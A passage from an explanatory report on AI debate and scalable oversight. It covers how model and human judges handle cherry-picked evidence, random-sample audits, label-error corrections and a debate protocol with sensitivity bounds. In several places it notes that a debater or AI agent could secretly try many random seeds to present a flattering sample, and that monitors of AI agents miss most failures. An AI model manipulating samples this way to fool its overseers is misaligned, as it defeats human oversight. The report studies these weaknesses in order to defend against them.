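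A panel of three models chose a side by majority vote on 18.7 percent of these claims. Four newer models, each judging alone, did so on 21.3 to 48.0 percent. Xu had strongly encouraged the judges to answer "conflicting" by including a detailed definition and three worked examples in the instructions. When Xu cut the instructions to the four verdicts and a short explanation of each, all four models chose a side on about 60 percent of the claims.

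| Judge | Chose a side with the detailed instructions | With the short instructions | With the detailed instructions, after listing the evidence for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

Two of the model judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu gave each model the same evidence again in a fresh conversation and asked only whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations from each side, for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models did not answer reliably enough for Xu to draw a conclusion about them.

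Having the judge list the evidence on each side before deciding helped three of the four models. With this step, GPT-5.6 Terra chose a side less often on conflicting claims, but it also wrongly answered "conflicting" on 20 percent of the claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9 percent.

Voting hid some of the disagreement. In about half of the panel's errors, one of the three models had not chosen a side and the other two outvoted it. If a single vote for "conflicting" had decided the verdict, the panel would have chosen a side on only 10 percent of the conflicting claims, but its accuracy on one-sided claims would have fallen from 78 to 67 percent.

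These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may not be reliable. When two people independently reviewed 20 claims, one marked three as conflicting and the other marked two, with no overlap. Some of the errors Xu counts may be reasonable disagreements.

Xu's results do not show that judges overreact to exceptions. One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence was that they don't in healthy people, with a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96 percent. It followed the general pattern and ignored the exception, whereas the critic wants the judge of the complaints to do the opposite.

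"Conflicting" would also often be the wrong verdict on a claim about frequency. If a judge reads 100 complaints chosen at random and finds 96 good ones and four bad ones, the sample clearly supports "at least 90 percent". But a judge who followed Xu's detailed instructions might call the evidence conflicting, because the four bad complaints count as evidence against the claim. The gap between noticing and deciding does carry over to the complaints. A model judge may be able to say that the critic has shown only one file out of 10,000 and still reject the report because of that file.

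A judge can also give a critic too much credit simply for disagreeing. In the two model pairings where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic did not help, the judge checked the answer far less often once a critic joined the debate. It summarised the critic's disagreement instead of verifying it. In the complaints example, a judge that verifies the double charge also has to check whether one bad file shows a high rate of bad files.

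### Fallacies in a debate

In the study by Liu and colleagues, 369 people each read one debate between two AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers started with four ordinary debates and had a model rewrite one side's arguments in one of four ways: adding logical fallacies, adding unnecessary jargon, making them longer, or anchoring readers on early information. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, which let the researchers separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

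Together, the four techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimate for fallacies alone was 7.1 points, but its interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so it was not statistically significant. Each of the other three techniques had too few readers to show a significant effect by itself.

This is weak evidence about exceptions. Hasty generalization was only one of the seven fallacies the researchers used, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from the effects of the other six. Readers also had to decide who had committed a particular crime, which did not require them to judge how often something happens. Finally, the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI models toward the rewritten side and shifted none away from it. The techniques they tested may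 therefore be more effective than those in a typical debate.

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than rhetoric. Readers chose the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second.

### Whether training and warnings help

People can learn to be more careful with small samples. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught participants the law of large numbers, that larger random samples tend to give more accurate estimates. Some read a four-page explanation about estimating the share of blue gumballs in an urn, and others saw the rule applied to three everyday problems.

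The participants then wrote answers to 18 new problems. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a few minutes each day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer is that Keith has seen far fewer results than the old man. Both kinds of training led people to use statistical ideas more often and better. People who had seen only worked examples improved as much on unfamiliar kinds of problems as on the kind they had practised. In another experiment, training helped even when the researchers tested people in a setting unrelated to it.

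The need for such training varies with the subject. In earlier research that Fong and colleagues describe, most people reasoned statistically about lotteries. Slightly more than half of answers about sports and academic results were statistical, compared with only about a quarter of those about personal impressions, such as whether to take a course after visiting one class. Most judges probably see a company's treatment of its customers as more like a matter of impressions than like a lottery.

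A judge with this training should recognise that one complaint is too small a sample to show much about 10,000. But a critic who shows 300 hand-picked bad complaints might still mislead a judge who has learned only to distrust small samples. In the experiment by López-Pérez and colleagues, students who had taken more statistics were no better at allowing for hidden balls. The most reflective students were more likely to overestimate the share of red balls, because they applied the mistaken method more consistently. Training for judges therefore has to cover how the critic chose the cases as well as how many there are.

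Warnings have had mixed results. Telling readers that the woman on welfare was atypical did not stop her case from affecting their attitudes, and telling students that some balls were hidden did not improve their guesses. But when Enke added an on-screen reminder of the numbers that participants could not see, neglect of those numbers fell by about half. Enke's participants already knew the rule for hiding numbers, so the reminder probably helped because they could work out a correction once they remembered the hidden ones. The students' warning was too vague for them to do that.

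Noticing manipulation may help too. In Liu and colleagues' study, readers who correctly identified the side using a manipulative technique chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But only 30 percent of readers identified it. Readers were asked after they had given their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist covering the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments, but they have not tested one.

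Instructions can change what a model judge does, as the different results from Xu's detailed and short instructions show. But for a claim about frequency, the instructions should have the judge report how many cases fall on each side and how they were chosen, rather than encourage it to call mixed evidence conflicting.

"Beware of cherry-picking" is therefore a poor warning for both human and model judges. It would be better to tell them that the critic searched all 10,000 files and chose the worst one, and that even a company that mishandled 1 percent of its complaints would have given the critic 100 mishandled ones to choose from.

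## Estimating the frequency from a random sample

A judge who knows that the critic chose the worst of 10,000 files can disregard the double-charged customer, but still does not know how many complaints the company mishandled. To estimate this number, the judge should read 100 complaints drawn at random. Auditors and public health insurers have long estimated error rates this way, and their rulebooks cover most of the ways it can go wrong.

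### Getting a complete list

A random sample can describe only the list it came from, which statisticians call the sampling frame. Suppose the company received 10,500 complaints, mishandled 1,400 of them and then deleted 500 of the mishandled ones. It mishandled 13.3 percent of all complaints but only 9 percent of the 10,000 still on file, so a random sample of those files will tend to support the false claim that it handled at least 90 percent of complaints properly.

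PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, warns that auditors cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents when looking for unrecorded sales. If the complaints came by post, the judge could draw 50 letters at random from the mailroom's log and look for each one in the complaints file. If 500 of 10,500 complaints had been deleted, the chance that at least one of the 50 would be missing is about 91 percent. Gaps in the numbering of the complaints are another sign of deletion.

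If nobody can find the file for a sampled complaint, the judge should not draw a replacement, because the company would then benefit from losing its worst files. PCAOB tells auditors that they should ordinarily count such an item as a deviation. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, has a similar rule. Its *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) treats a payment as improper if the doctor or hospital does not supply the records. If three of the judge's 100 files were missing and 14 of the other 97 were exceptions, the judge would report 17 exceptions and add that three were missing files.

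### Letting neither side choose the cases

Every complaint on the list needs a known chance of selection that is greater than zero. In a simple random sample of 100 from 10,000, each complaint has the same 1 percent chance. The judge can draw one in three steps:

1. Number the complaints from 1 to 10,000 and give both debaters a copy of the final list.
2. Take a seed, the number that starts a random-number program, from a source that neither debater controls, such as the next day's lottery draw.
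3. Run a program that both sides have agreed on, and record the seed so that anyone can draw the same 100 complaints again.

CMS requires its contractors to document the program and the seed. The order of the steps matters too, because a debater who knows the seed before the list is final can rearrange it.

A debater who chooses the seed can distort the estimate even more. If 10 percent of the complaints are exceptions, about one seed in 500 produces a sample with 20 or more of them. A critic who privately tries 500 seeds can expect to find about one such sample, and the judge can reproduce it exactly. The agent could search for a flattering sample in the same way. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that an audited organisation that controls the sample can make it look representative even when the full data break the rules.

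Drawing whole weeks instead of single complaints saves effort but can produce a badly wrong estimate. The company described earlier handled 80 complaints a week correctly for 50 weeks and then mishandled 3,000 a week for two. A judge who draws four of those weeks at random and reads every complaint in them has an 85 percent chance of missing both bad weeks. The judge would then find 320 well-handled complaints and no exceptions, although the company mishandled 60 percent of the total. A simple random sample of 100 complaints would contain about 60 exceptions.

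Grouping complaints can also help, if the judge samples from every group. For the company that mishandled all 800 of its Portuguese complaints and 100 of the other 9,200, simple random samples of 100 include eight Portuguese complaints on average. But one sample might include four and another 13, and the estimated rate rises or falls with that number. A stratified sample fixes the numbers at eight Portuguese complaints and 92 others. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, falls from 2.9 percentage points to 1.0. A simple random sample would have to be nearly eight times as large to be as precise.

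The gain is this large only because language predicts the outcome so well in this example. To learn more about a small group, a judge can also read 50 Portuguese complaints and 50 others, but then has to weight each group's rate by its share of the file. Without the weights, the estimated exception rate would be about 50 percent, while the company's true rate is 9 percent.

### Labelling the complaints

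Before the draw, the judge should turn the agreed meaning of "handled" into a written test that covers awkward cases, such as a partial refund or a withdrawn complaint. Two people can try the test on 20 complaints from outside the sample. If they disagree about five, the test is too vague.

Every label, whether "exception" or "well handled", helps one side of the dispute, so the person who labels the files should not know what the agent claimed or how many exceptions would refute it. They should see only the policy, the written test and the files, without comments from either debater. If the critic's chosen complaints also need checking, the judge can mix them with the random ones and separate them again afterwards. A run of lenient labels just as the count of exceptions nears the limit suggests that the blinding has failed.

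After the sample is labelled, the agent may argue that an exception should not count because it was a freak event. Auditors often hear the same argument. The standard of AUASB, Australia's audit standards board, lets them treat a deviation in a sample as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and they must do extra work to become highly certain that it does not affect the rest of the population. Being unusual is not a good enough reason to exclude a mistake such as a mistyped account number, because almost every mistake is unusual if described in enough detail.

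### How many to read, and when to stop

The precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many cases it contains. The margin of error in the table is 1.96 standard errors, calculated for a file of 10,000 complaints with an exception rate near 10 percent.

| Complaints read | Margin of error | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 percentage points | 1 day |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 4 days |
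| 1,000 | ±1.8 points | 10 days |
| 2,600 | ±1.0 point | 26 days |

Halving the margin of error means reading about four times as many complaints. The size of the file has very little effect on the margin unless the file is small, so a random sample of 100 complaints gives nearly the same margin for a file of a million as for a file of 10,000.

A judge who can read a sample of only 100 might set this rule in advance: 16 or more exceptions count against the claim, four or fewer count as strong support, and anything in between leaves the matter open. If the true exception rate is exactly 10 percent, the sample will contain 16 or more exceptions only 4 percent of the time. It would contain that many 87 percent of the time for a company with a 20 percent exception rate, but only 43 percent of the time for one with a 15 percent rate.

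Smaller samples are enough if the judge expects almost no exceptions. In a PCAOB example, an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5 percent. If a sample of 60 items contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low, but two or more deviations may make that risk too high. If the true rate were 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations less than 5 percent of the time. For a limit of 10 percent, 29 complaints without an exception give the same assurance.

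The judge must also fix the stopping point in advance, since a debater who can end the reading at will can nearly always find a point where the sample favors its side. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent and the critic stops at the first exception. There is a 52 percent chance that this comes within the first seven complaints, in which case exceptions make up at least one-seventh, or 14 percent, of the complaints read. In a fixed sample of 100, the share reaches 14 percent only about 12 percent of the time. The judge should be suspicious of a report based on 37 complaints if nobody specified that number beforehand.

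Some rules let the judge look at the results after every complaint and stop early without this problem. One uses the likelihood ratio for an exception rate of 20 percent against 10 percent. The ratio starts at 1, doubles with each exception and is multiplied by 8/9 with each well-handled complaint. If the true rate is 10 percent, the next complaint leaves the ratio unchanged on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. So the judge can reject the claim as soon as the ratio reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk of rejecting a true claim.

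In return for this freedom, the judge needs stronger evidence. After 100 complaints, the ratio reaches 20 only if at least 19 are exceptions, whereas the fixed rule requires 16. The ratio is also poor at detecting exception rates only slightly above 10 percent, because it compares 10 percent with 20 percent.

*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives a way to calculate a range for the true rate after each draw. The ranges are valid whenever the reader decides to stop, and they account for each draw removing one case from a finite list. In the paper's example, someone draws balls from an urn to find out whether it holds more green or red ones, and can stop after 61 balls with 95 percent confidence in the answer.

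### Reporting 14 exceptions in 100

Suppose the judge reads all 100 complaints and finds 14 exceptions. The best estimate of the exception rate is then 14 percent, which is more than the 10 percent the claim allows. But if the true rate were 10 percent, a sample of this size would contain 14 or more exceptions about 12 percent of the time, so the result could easily be due to chance. It would contain 20 or more only about 0.2 percent of the time, so a result that high would be hard to attribute to chance.

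A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The Wilson interval includes every rate *r* for which the observed share is within 1.96 standard errors of *r*:

|0.14 − *r*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/100)

Solving for *r* gives an interval of about 8.5 to 22 percent. If many judges drew samples and calculated intervals this way, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

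The more familiar textbook interval puts the observed 14 percent under the square root in place of *r*. When the sample contains no exceptions, its standard error becomes zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the judge had proved that the company never makes mistakes. For no exceptions in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that textbook 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

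The agent's limit of 10 percent lies inside the judge's interval, so the sample neither refutes the claim nor establishes it. The verdict then depends on who has the burden of proof, and auditors and insurers place it differently. An auditor following PCAOB wants evidence that the deviation rate is below the tolerable limit, and an estimate of 14 percent does not provide it. When CMS demands money back from a doctor or hospital, it usually asks only for the lower limit of a one-sided 90 percent interval, which gives the doctor or hospital the benefit of the doubt. For 14 exceptions in 100, that limit is about 10 percent, within the one-point tolerance that the debaters agreed on. So whichever debater has the burden of proof fails to meet it. The debaters also need to agree on who has the burden before the draw, because afterwards each will want it to fall on the other.

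### Correcting for mislabelled complaints

The interval accounts for chance in which complaints are sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. Suppose the judge mislabels 5 percent of the mishandled complaints and 5 percent of the well-handled ones. If the company mishandled 1,000 of the 10,000 complaints, a judge who read them all would miss 50 of these and wrongly flag 450 of the other 9,000. The judge would count 950 + 450 = 1,400 exceptions, or 14 percent. The 14 exceptions in the sample are therefore what we would expect from a company that only just meets the claim.

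To correct for this, let *r* be the true exception rate, *q* the rate the judge observes and *e* the share of labels that are wrong in each direction. Then

*q* = *r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*e*, so *r* = (*q* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

With *q* = 0.14 and *e* = 0.05, *r* is 0.09/0.9, or 10 percent. If the two error rates differ, and the judge catches a share *s* of true exceptions and wrongly flags a share *f* of well-handled complaints, the same steps give *r* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

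Mislabelling also makes the judge's decision rule less reliable. If the true exception rate is 10 percent, mislabelling raises the chance of counting 16 or more exceptions from 4 percent to 32 percent, and of counting 20 or more from 0.2 percent to about 6 percent.

Applying the correction to both ends of the Wilson interval changes it from 8.5–22 percent to about 4–19 percent, assuming the judge knows the error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that allows for having to estimate them. Suppose the judge labels 100 complaints that experts know are exceptions and 100 they know are fine, and gets five wrong in each group. The interval widens to about 1–20 percent. Nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from the well-handled complaints, because there are many more of them in the sample to mislabel. The judge should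 therefore test themselves on more than five well-handled complaints for every exception, according to a rule derived in the same paper.

Preventing the errors is usually better than correcting for them. A second person can reread the 14 flagged files, mixed with some unflagged ones so that the first label is hard to guess. A complaint then counts as an exception only if both readers flag it. If the second reader is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, a true rate of 10 percent shows up as about 9.3 percent instead of 14.

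The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. If the judge finds three exceptions in 100 cases and assumes 5 percent error in each direction, the corrected rate is about −2 percent. Either the low count is due to chance or the judge makes fewer mistakes than they assumed.

### Having a model label the whole file

An AI model can label all 10,000 complaints in the time it takes a person to read a few, but it will make mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small sample of human labels to estimate how far off the model's total is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate as the model's exception rate minus its average error in the human-labelled sample.

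Suppose the model flags 1,800 of the 10,000 complaints, or 18 percent. In the random sample of 100, the judge found 14 exceptions and the model flagged 19 complaints. The model missed two of the exceptions and wrongly flagged seven other complaints. It therefore overstated the rate in the sample by five percentage points, and the corrected estimate for the whole file is 18 − 5 = 13 percent. The margin of error is about 5.8 points, compared with 6.8 for the judge's labels alone. Without the model, the judge would have to read nearly 40 more complaints to get the same margin.

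A worse model can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone would. For example, if the model had disagreed with the judge about 20 of the 100 complaints, with the same overall bias, the margin would have been 8.7 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight, *λ*, on the model's labels. The judge uses these labels in full at *λ* = 1 and ignores them at *λ* = 0. With *λ* = 0.5, the estimate in the first example is 0.5 × 18 + (14 − 0.5 × 19) = 13.5 percent. The best choice of *λ* gives an estimate at least as precise as the human labels alone.

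People can use their own readings to estimate the rate directly, or use them only to measure the model's error rates and then apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to its labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if exceptions are 10 percent of the file, the model has to label about 93 percent of each kind of complaint correctly before the second method gives a better estimate. None of the seven models they tested met the equivalent standard on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but the older GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

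A model's accuracy varies greatly with the task. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between pairs of answers only 68 percent of the time, which is too low at any exception rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if two peer-review comments were similar. The model correctly identified 87 percent of the similar pairs and 97 percent of the others, which would be accurate enough for the complaints. But a model may not read complaints as well as it compares reviews, so the judge has to measure the model's accuracy on this file.

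The files for that check should come from the same random sample. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of exceptions and wrongly flags 10 percent of well-handled complaints. Its bias was measured on last year's complaints, of which 40 percent were exceptions. The model flagged 38 percent of all complaints, two points below the true rate. This year only 10 percent are exceptions, and it flags 17 percent, seven points above the true rate. Prediction-powered inference with last year's correction adds two points and gives 19 percent, almost twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or the correct 10 percent. Lee and colleagues show that this result holds in general when the exception rate changes but the model's error rates do not. If this year's complaints are also harder to read, those error rates may change, and both methods can fail.

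*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI models that check AI transaction agents and found that they recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch, the checker reported no failures. No formula can correct that zero without human labels, because a checker that cannot recognise failures would report zero whether or not the batch contained any.

The judge can also use the model to help choose which files to read. Suppose the model flags 1,000 complaints, and the judge reads a random 50 of those and a random 50 of the other 9,000. Each flagged file the judge reads then represents 20 complaints, and each unflagged file represents 180. If the judge finds 30 exceptions among the flagged files and two among the unflagged, the estimated total is 30 × 20 + 2 × 180 = 960, or 9.6 percent of all complaints. A judge who read only flagged files would have missed more than a third of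 the estimated exceptions.

*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) extends this to audits that depend on the model's score and on everything the auditor has seen so far, and its intervals remain valid if the auditor stops early. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses predictions of which labels are wrong to choose which records to verify. Its method typically reached the target precision with substantially fewer checks than other methods that allow early stopping.

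### Why the rules have to come first

These precautions matter more because recent research suggests that it is very hard for the judge to tell from a finished sample whether someone has manipulated it.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed an automated decision. In its example, a bank tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. The bank does not mention that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Both explanations are true, but the bank says it prefers short explanations, so it should have given her the second.

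One study tested whether an auditor could notice cherry-picked explanations of a model trained on census data. The researchers generated explanations with and without a ban on mentioning sensitive features, using many random seeds. Explanations are commonly judged by how few features they change, and in 25 of 100 comparisons, those produced under the ban changed fewer than the unrestricted ones. Changing the seed often made more difference than the cherry-picking did, so the cherry-picked explanations looked like ordinary variation.

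In another test, an auditor who checked ten cases against the stated selection rule would have found no violations, while one who checked 100 would have found eight. Larger audits therefore help, but Hinns and colleagues point out that even an auditor who can reproduce every result cannot tell how many others the provider produced and discarded. They conclude that fixing the procedure in advance is a better safeguard than trying to detect selection afterwards.

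Work on other kinds of selection supports the same conclusion. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) examines tests for selective reporting in collections of scientific results. If only a small share of researchers report selectively, no valid test of the kind it studies can reliably detect the practice, so passing such a test is weak evidence of honesty. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) find that a developer can try many reasonable models, report the one that suits it and still pass an audit of its data and code. The audit can expose this only if the developer was required to register its search plan beforehand.

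The complaints are an easier case in one respect, because there is a single true exception rate and a judge who distrusts a sample can draw a new one. But that means reading another 100 complaints, and a judge who sees only the critic's sample, with its 20 exceptions, cannot tell whether it was an honest draw from a bad company or the draw that best suited the critic out of 500 from a company that meets the claim. Recording the list, the source of the seed, the test for an exception, the stopping rule and the calculation before the draw prevents the critic from choosing any of them after seeing the results.

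A test written in advance can turn out to be a bad one. It may overlook complaints that the company settled with a voucher, for example. The judge can then change the test, as long as the report gives the result under both versions and explains when and why the change came. If the two versions give rates of 14 and 13 percent, the change hardly matters, but if they give 14 and 7 percent, the dispute is really about the definition.

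### What a random sample cannot do

Random samples are a poor way to check claims that allow very few exceptions. Suppose the agent had claimed that the company handled at least 99.9 percent of the 10,000 complaints correctly, which allows ten exceptions. The judge would have to read about 2,400 complaints and find no exceptions to be 95 percent confident that the file contains no more than ten. A margin of one percentage point is useful when the exception rate is near 10 percent, but it is useless here because it is ten times the 0.1 percent rate that the claim allows. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore recommends setting the margin relative to the rate. For claims like this, a critic who searches the whole file is more useful than a random sample.

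Random sampling also requires a list of cases to draw from, and many claims about what usually happens cover cases nobody can list, such as next year's complaints or the customers who were badly treated and never wrote. A judge can sample last year's complaints instead, but the result supports a claim only about those complaints. Extending it to other cases requires a separate argument that they are similar.

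The hardest problem for AI oversight is that the judge may be unable to label the cases. If the judge mislabels 30 percent of exceptions and 30 percent of non-exceptions, a true exception rate of 10 percent shows up as 34 percent and a true rate of 20 percent as 38. The ten-point difference shrinks to four, and the judge needs about 16 times as many complaints as an error-free judge to measure the rate equally precisely. If the error rate is 50 percent, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the correction formula divides by zero, so reading more cases does not help. The judge then needs help with each case, which the two debaters could provide by arguing over complaints that neither of them chose.

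## Debate rules that make the frequency decide

The judge has time for about 100 of the 10,000 complaints, so a small number of files must decide any debate about them. Under the one-flaw rule, the critic can win by choosing one bad file. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which the agent first says which files are bad, and after that only a file it labelled wrongly counts against it.

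### Labelling every case first

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers about single cases into an answer about the whole. In the running example of Li and colleagues, Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the rule is that it is justified if most published papers on the subject support it. The debate then has four steps:

1. Alice labels every paper as supporting the assumption or not. If her labels do not produce her conclusion under the agreed rule, she loses at once.
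2. Bob, the critic, calculates how heavily the conclusion depends on a few labels. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of her labels at random and contests it.
4. The judge checks that paper. Alice wins if her label is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong. If the paper is too hard to check directly, Alice splits her label into smaller claims and the steps repeat.

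Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice labels 66 of them, or two-thirds, as supporting. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 labels are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which labels are false or having read the papers, and have slightly more than a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false label. Eight such checks would expose at least one about 90 percent of the time.

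If Alice labels only 50 of the 99 papers as supporting, a single false label could reverse the result. Bob's chance of finding it in one check is 1 in 50, and he would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. He doesn't need to do this under the protocol, because Alice loses if he shows that her majority depends on one paper.

Bob gains nothing by producing a paper that Alice labelled as not supporting the claim, because she has already said so. Likewise, if the agent listed the double-charged customer as an exception, a critic who shows her file only confirms the agent's label. Her file helps the critic only if the agent labelled it as properly handled.

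### Measuring how thin a margin is

Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*, to decide whether a conclusion is too sensitive. A sensitive block is a set of labels that would reverse the conclusion if all of them changed. The value of *ρ* is the smallest total weight the labels can have if each weight is zero or more and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

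For a claim about frequency, the calculation is short. Suppose the claim needs at least *k* cases with the property, and the claimant has labelled *m* cases as having it. Reversing the conclusion takes *m* − *k* + 1 false labels, and any set of that many will do. The best weights are therefore equal, at 1/(*m* − *k* + 1) for each of the *m* labels, and

*ρ* = *m* / (*m* − *k* + 1).

If 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9, and if only 50 do, it is 50. For the claim that all 99 papers support the assumption, *ρ* is 99, because one false label on any paper would be enough to refute it.

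Bob also uses the weights to choose a label, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false labels form a sensitive block, so their weights sum to at least 1, out of a total of *ρ*. His chance of picking a false label is therefore at least 1/*ρ*.

### Arguments with several levels

A label can itself need an argument. Whether the company handled one complaint properly might depend on whether it paid the right amount, paid the right person and met the deadline. All three have to be true, so *ρ* for this step is 3.

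At each level, if the disputed label is false, the next label Bob picks is false with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*. Over *d* levels, the judge sees a false label with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 150 runs of the debate would expose a false conclusion with a probability of 90 percent. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging more than 970,000 items.

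Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker who wants to be right 90 percent of the time needs at least 0.8 × *ρ*^*d* judgments, which is 52 in this example. However the checker spreads its questions, it will probably miss some sensitive block, and a liar could put all the false labels there. This is true even if an honest critic helps the checker and both can see the whole argument.

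The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the only way to learn the verdict on a case is to ask for it. But a judge can sometimes find out another way. If the company's software closes every file that has a bank statement attached, the judge can settle 1,300 complaints by checking how the software works, and the lower bound no longer applies.

### Ten thousand labels

Suppose the agent labels 9,000 complaints as properly handled and 1,000 as exceptions. Whether it can defend a conclusion about how many were properly handled depends on how far the number it claims is below 9,000.

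| Conclusion | Fewest false labels if it is untrue | Sensitivity *ρ* | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 4,000 | 2.25 | 4 |
| At least 80 percent | 1,001 | 9 | 20 |
| At least 85 percent | 501 | 18 | 41 |
| At least 89 percent | 101 | 89 | about 200 |
| At least 90 percent | 1 | 9,000 | 8,100 |

If the company really handled fewer than 80 percent of the complaints properly, each check of a "properly handled" label has at least a 1 in 9 chance of finding a false one. The judge can do 20 such checks in about two hours.

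The claim "at least 90 percent" fails badly, although the agent's own count supports it. With exactly 9,000 complaints on the list, a single wrongly listed complaint would make the claim false, as with a majority of 50 in 99. Even with the tolerance of one percentage point that the two sides agreed on, the judge would have to read about 200 files, twice as many as there is time for. The agent can either defend a lower figure than the one it reports or find more complaints that the company handled well. If it could label 9,500 as properly handled, it could defend "at least 90 percent" with about 43 checks.

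An honest agent can lose with a true claim. The judge should record such a loss as "not shown", because the critic has found a thin margin but no false labels.

Declaring an exception slightly reduces the margin. If the agent is unsure about 100 complaints and moves them to the list of exceptions, *ρ* for "at least 80 percent" rises from 9 to just under 10. That increase is small compared with the benefit of removing 100 files that a critic might have contested, so the agent has good reason to declare the double-charged customer.

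### When an honest agent mislabels some files

The guarantee for an honest debater assumes that the debater can label every case correctly. Suppose instead that 2 percent of the agent's "properly handled" labels are honest mistakes, which is 180 out of 9,000. The company still handled at least 8,820 complaints properly, so "at least 80 percent" is true by a wide margin. Yet 20 random checks of those labels will find a mistake about a third of the time, and the agent loses if they find even one.

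The problem gets worse if the critic can choose which label to contest. Under the protocol, Bob is supposed to choose at random, but this doesn't need to be enforced because an honest Alice with perfect labels wins whatever he picks. Once there are 180 mistakes, a critic who searches the files will always find one. The search for the worst complaint then becomes a search for a mislabelled one, and the agent loses every time. The label should therefore be chosen by a random draw that neither side controls, like the one for the judge's own sample.

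The judge can also allow some errors. The table compares the honest agent with one whose conclusion is barely false, with 1,001 of its 9,000 labels wrong.

| Rule | Honest agent loses | Agent with a false conclusion loses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 checks, 1 error loses | 33% | 91% |
| 20 checks, 2 errors lose | 6% | 67% |
| 60 checks, 4 errors lose | 3% | 91% |
| 100 checks, 6 errors lose | 2% | 97% |

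Raising the limit protects the honest agent but lets more false conclusions through. Reading 60 files instead of 20 protects the honest agent and keeps false conclusions out, and the judge has time to read that many.

The limit has to allow for the judge's mistakes too. If the judge mislabels 5 percent of files in each direction, the judge and the honest agent will disagree about 6.8 percent of the files they check. With a limit of six in 100, the honest agent would lose 68 percent of the time. With a limit of 11, the honest agent would lose about 8 percent of the time and the agent with the false conclusion about 90 percent.

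Another fix is to drop the limit and use the errors to estimate the rate. If the judge checks 100 of the 9,000 labels and finds two wrong, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the share of wrong labels is 0.6 to 7 percent. This means the company handled between about 8,370 and 8,950 of those complaints properly. This range is narrower than the one the judge would get from reading 100 complaints without labels, because the agent has already labeled the complaints and the judge only has to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

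A developer could also make the reward proportional, so that the agent loses one of 100 points for each wrong label. The honest agent would average 98 points and the one with the false conclusion 89. Under this rule, a single mistake lowers the reward only slightly, but the agent has much less reason to avoid a false conclusion.

### Checking without a critic

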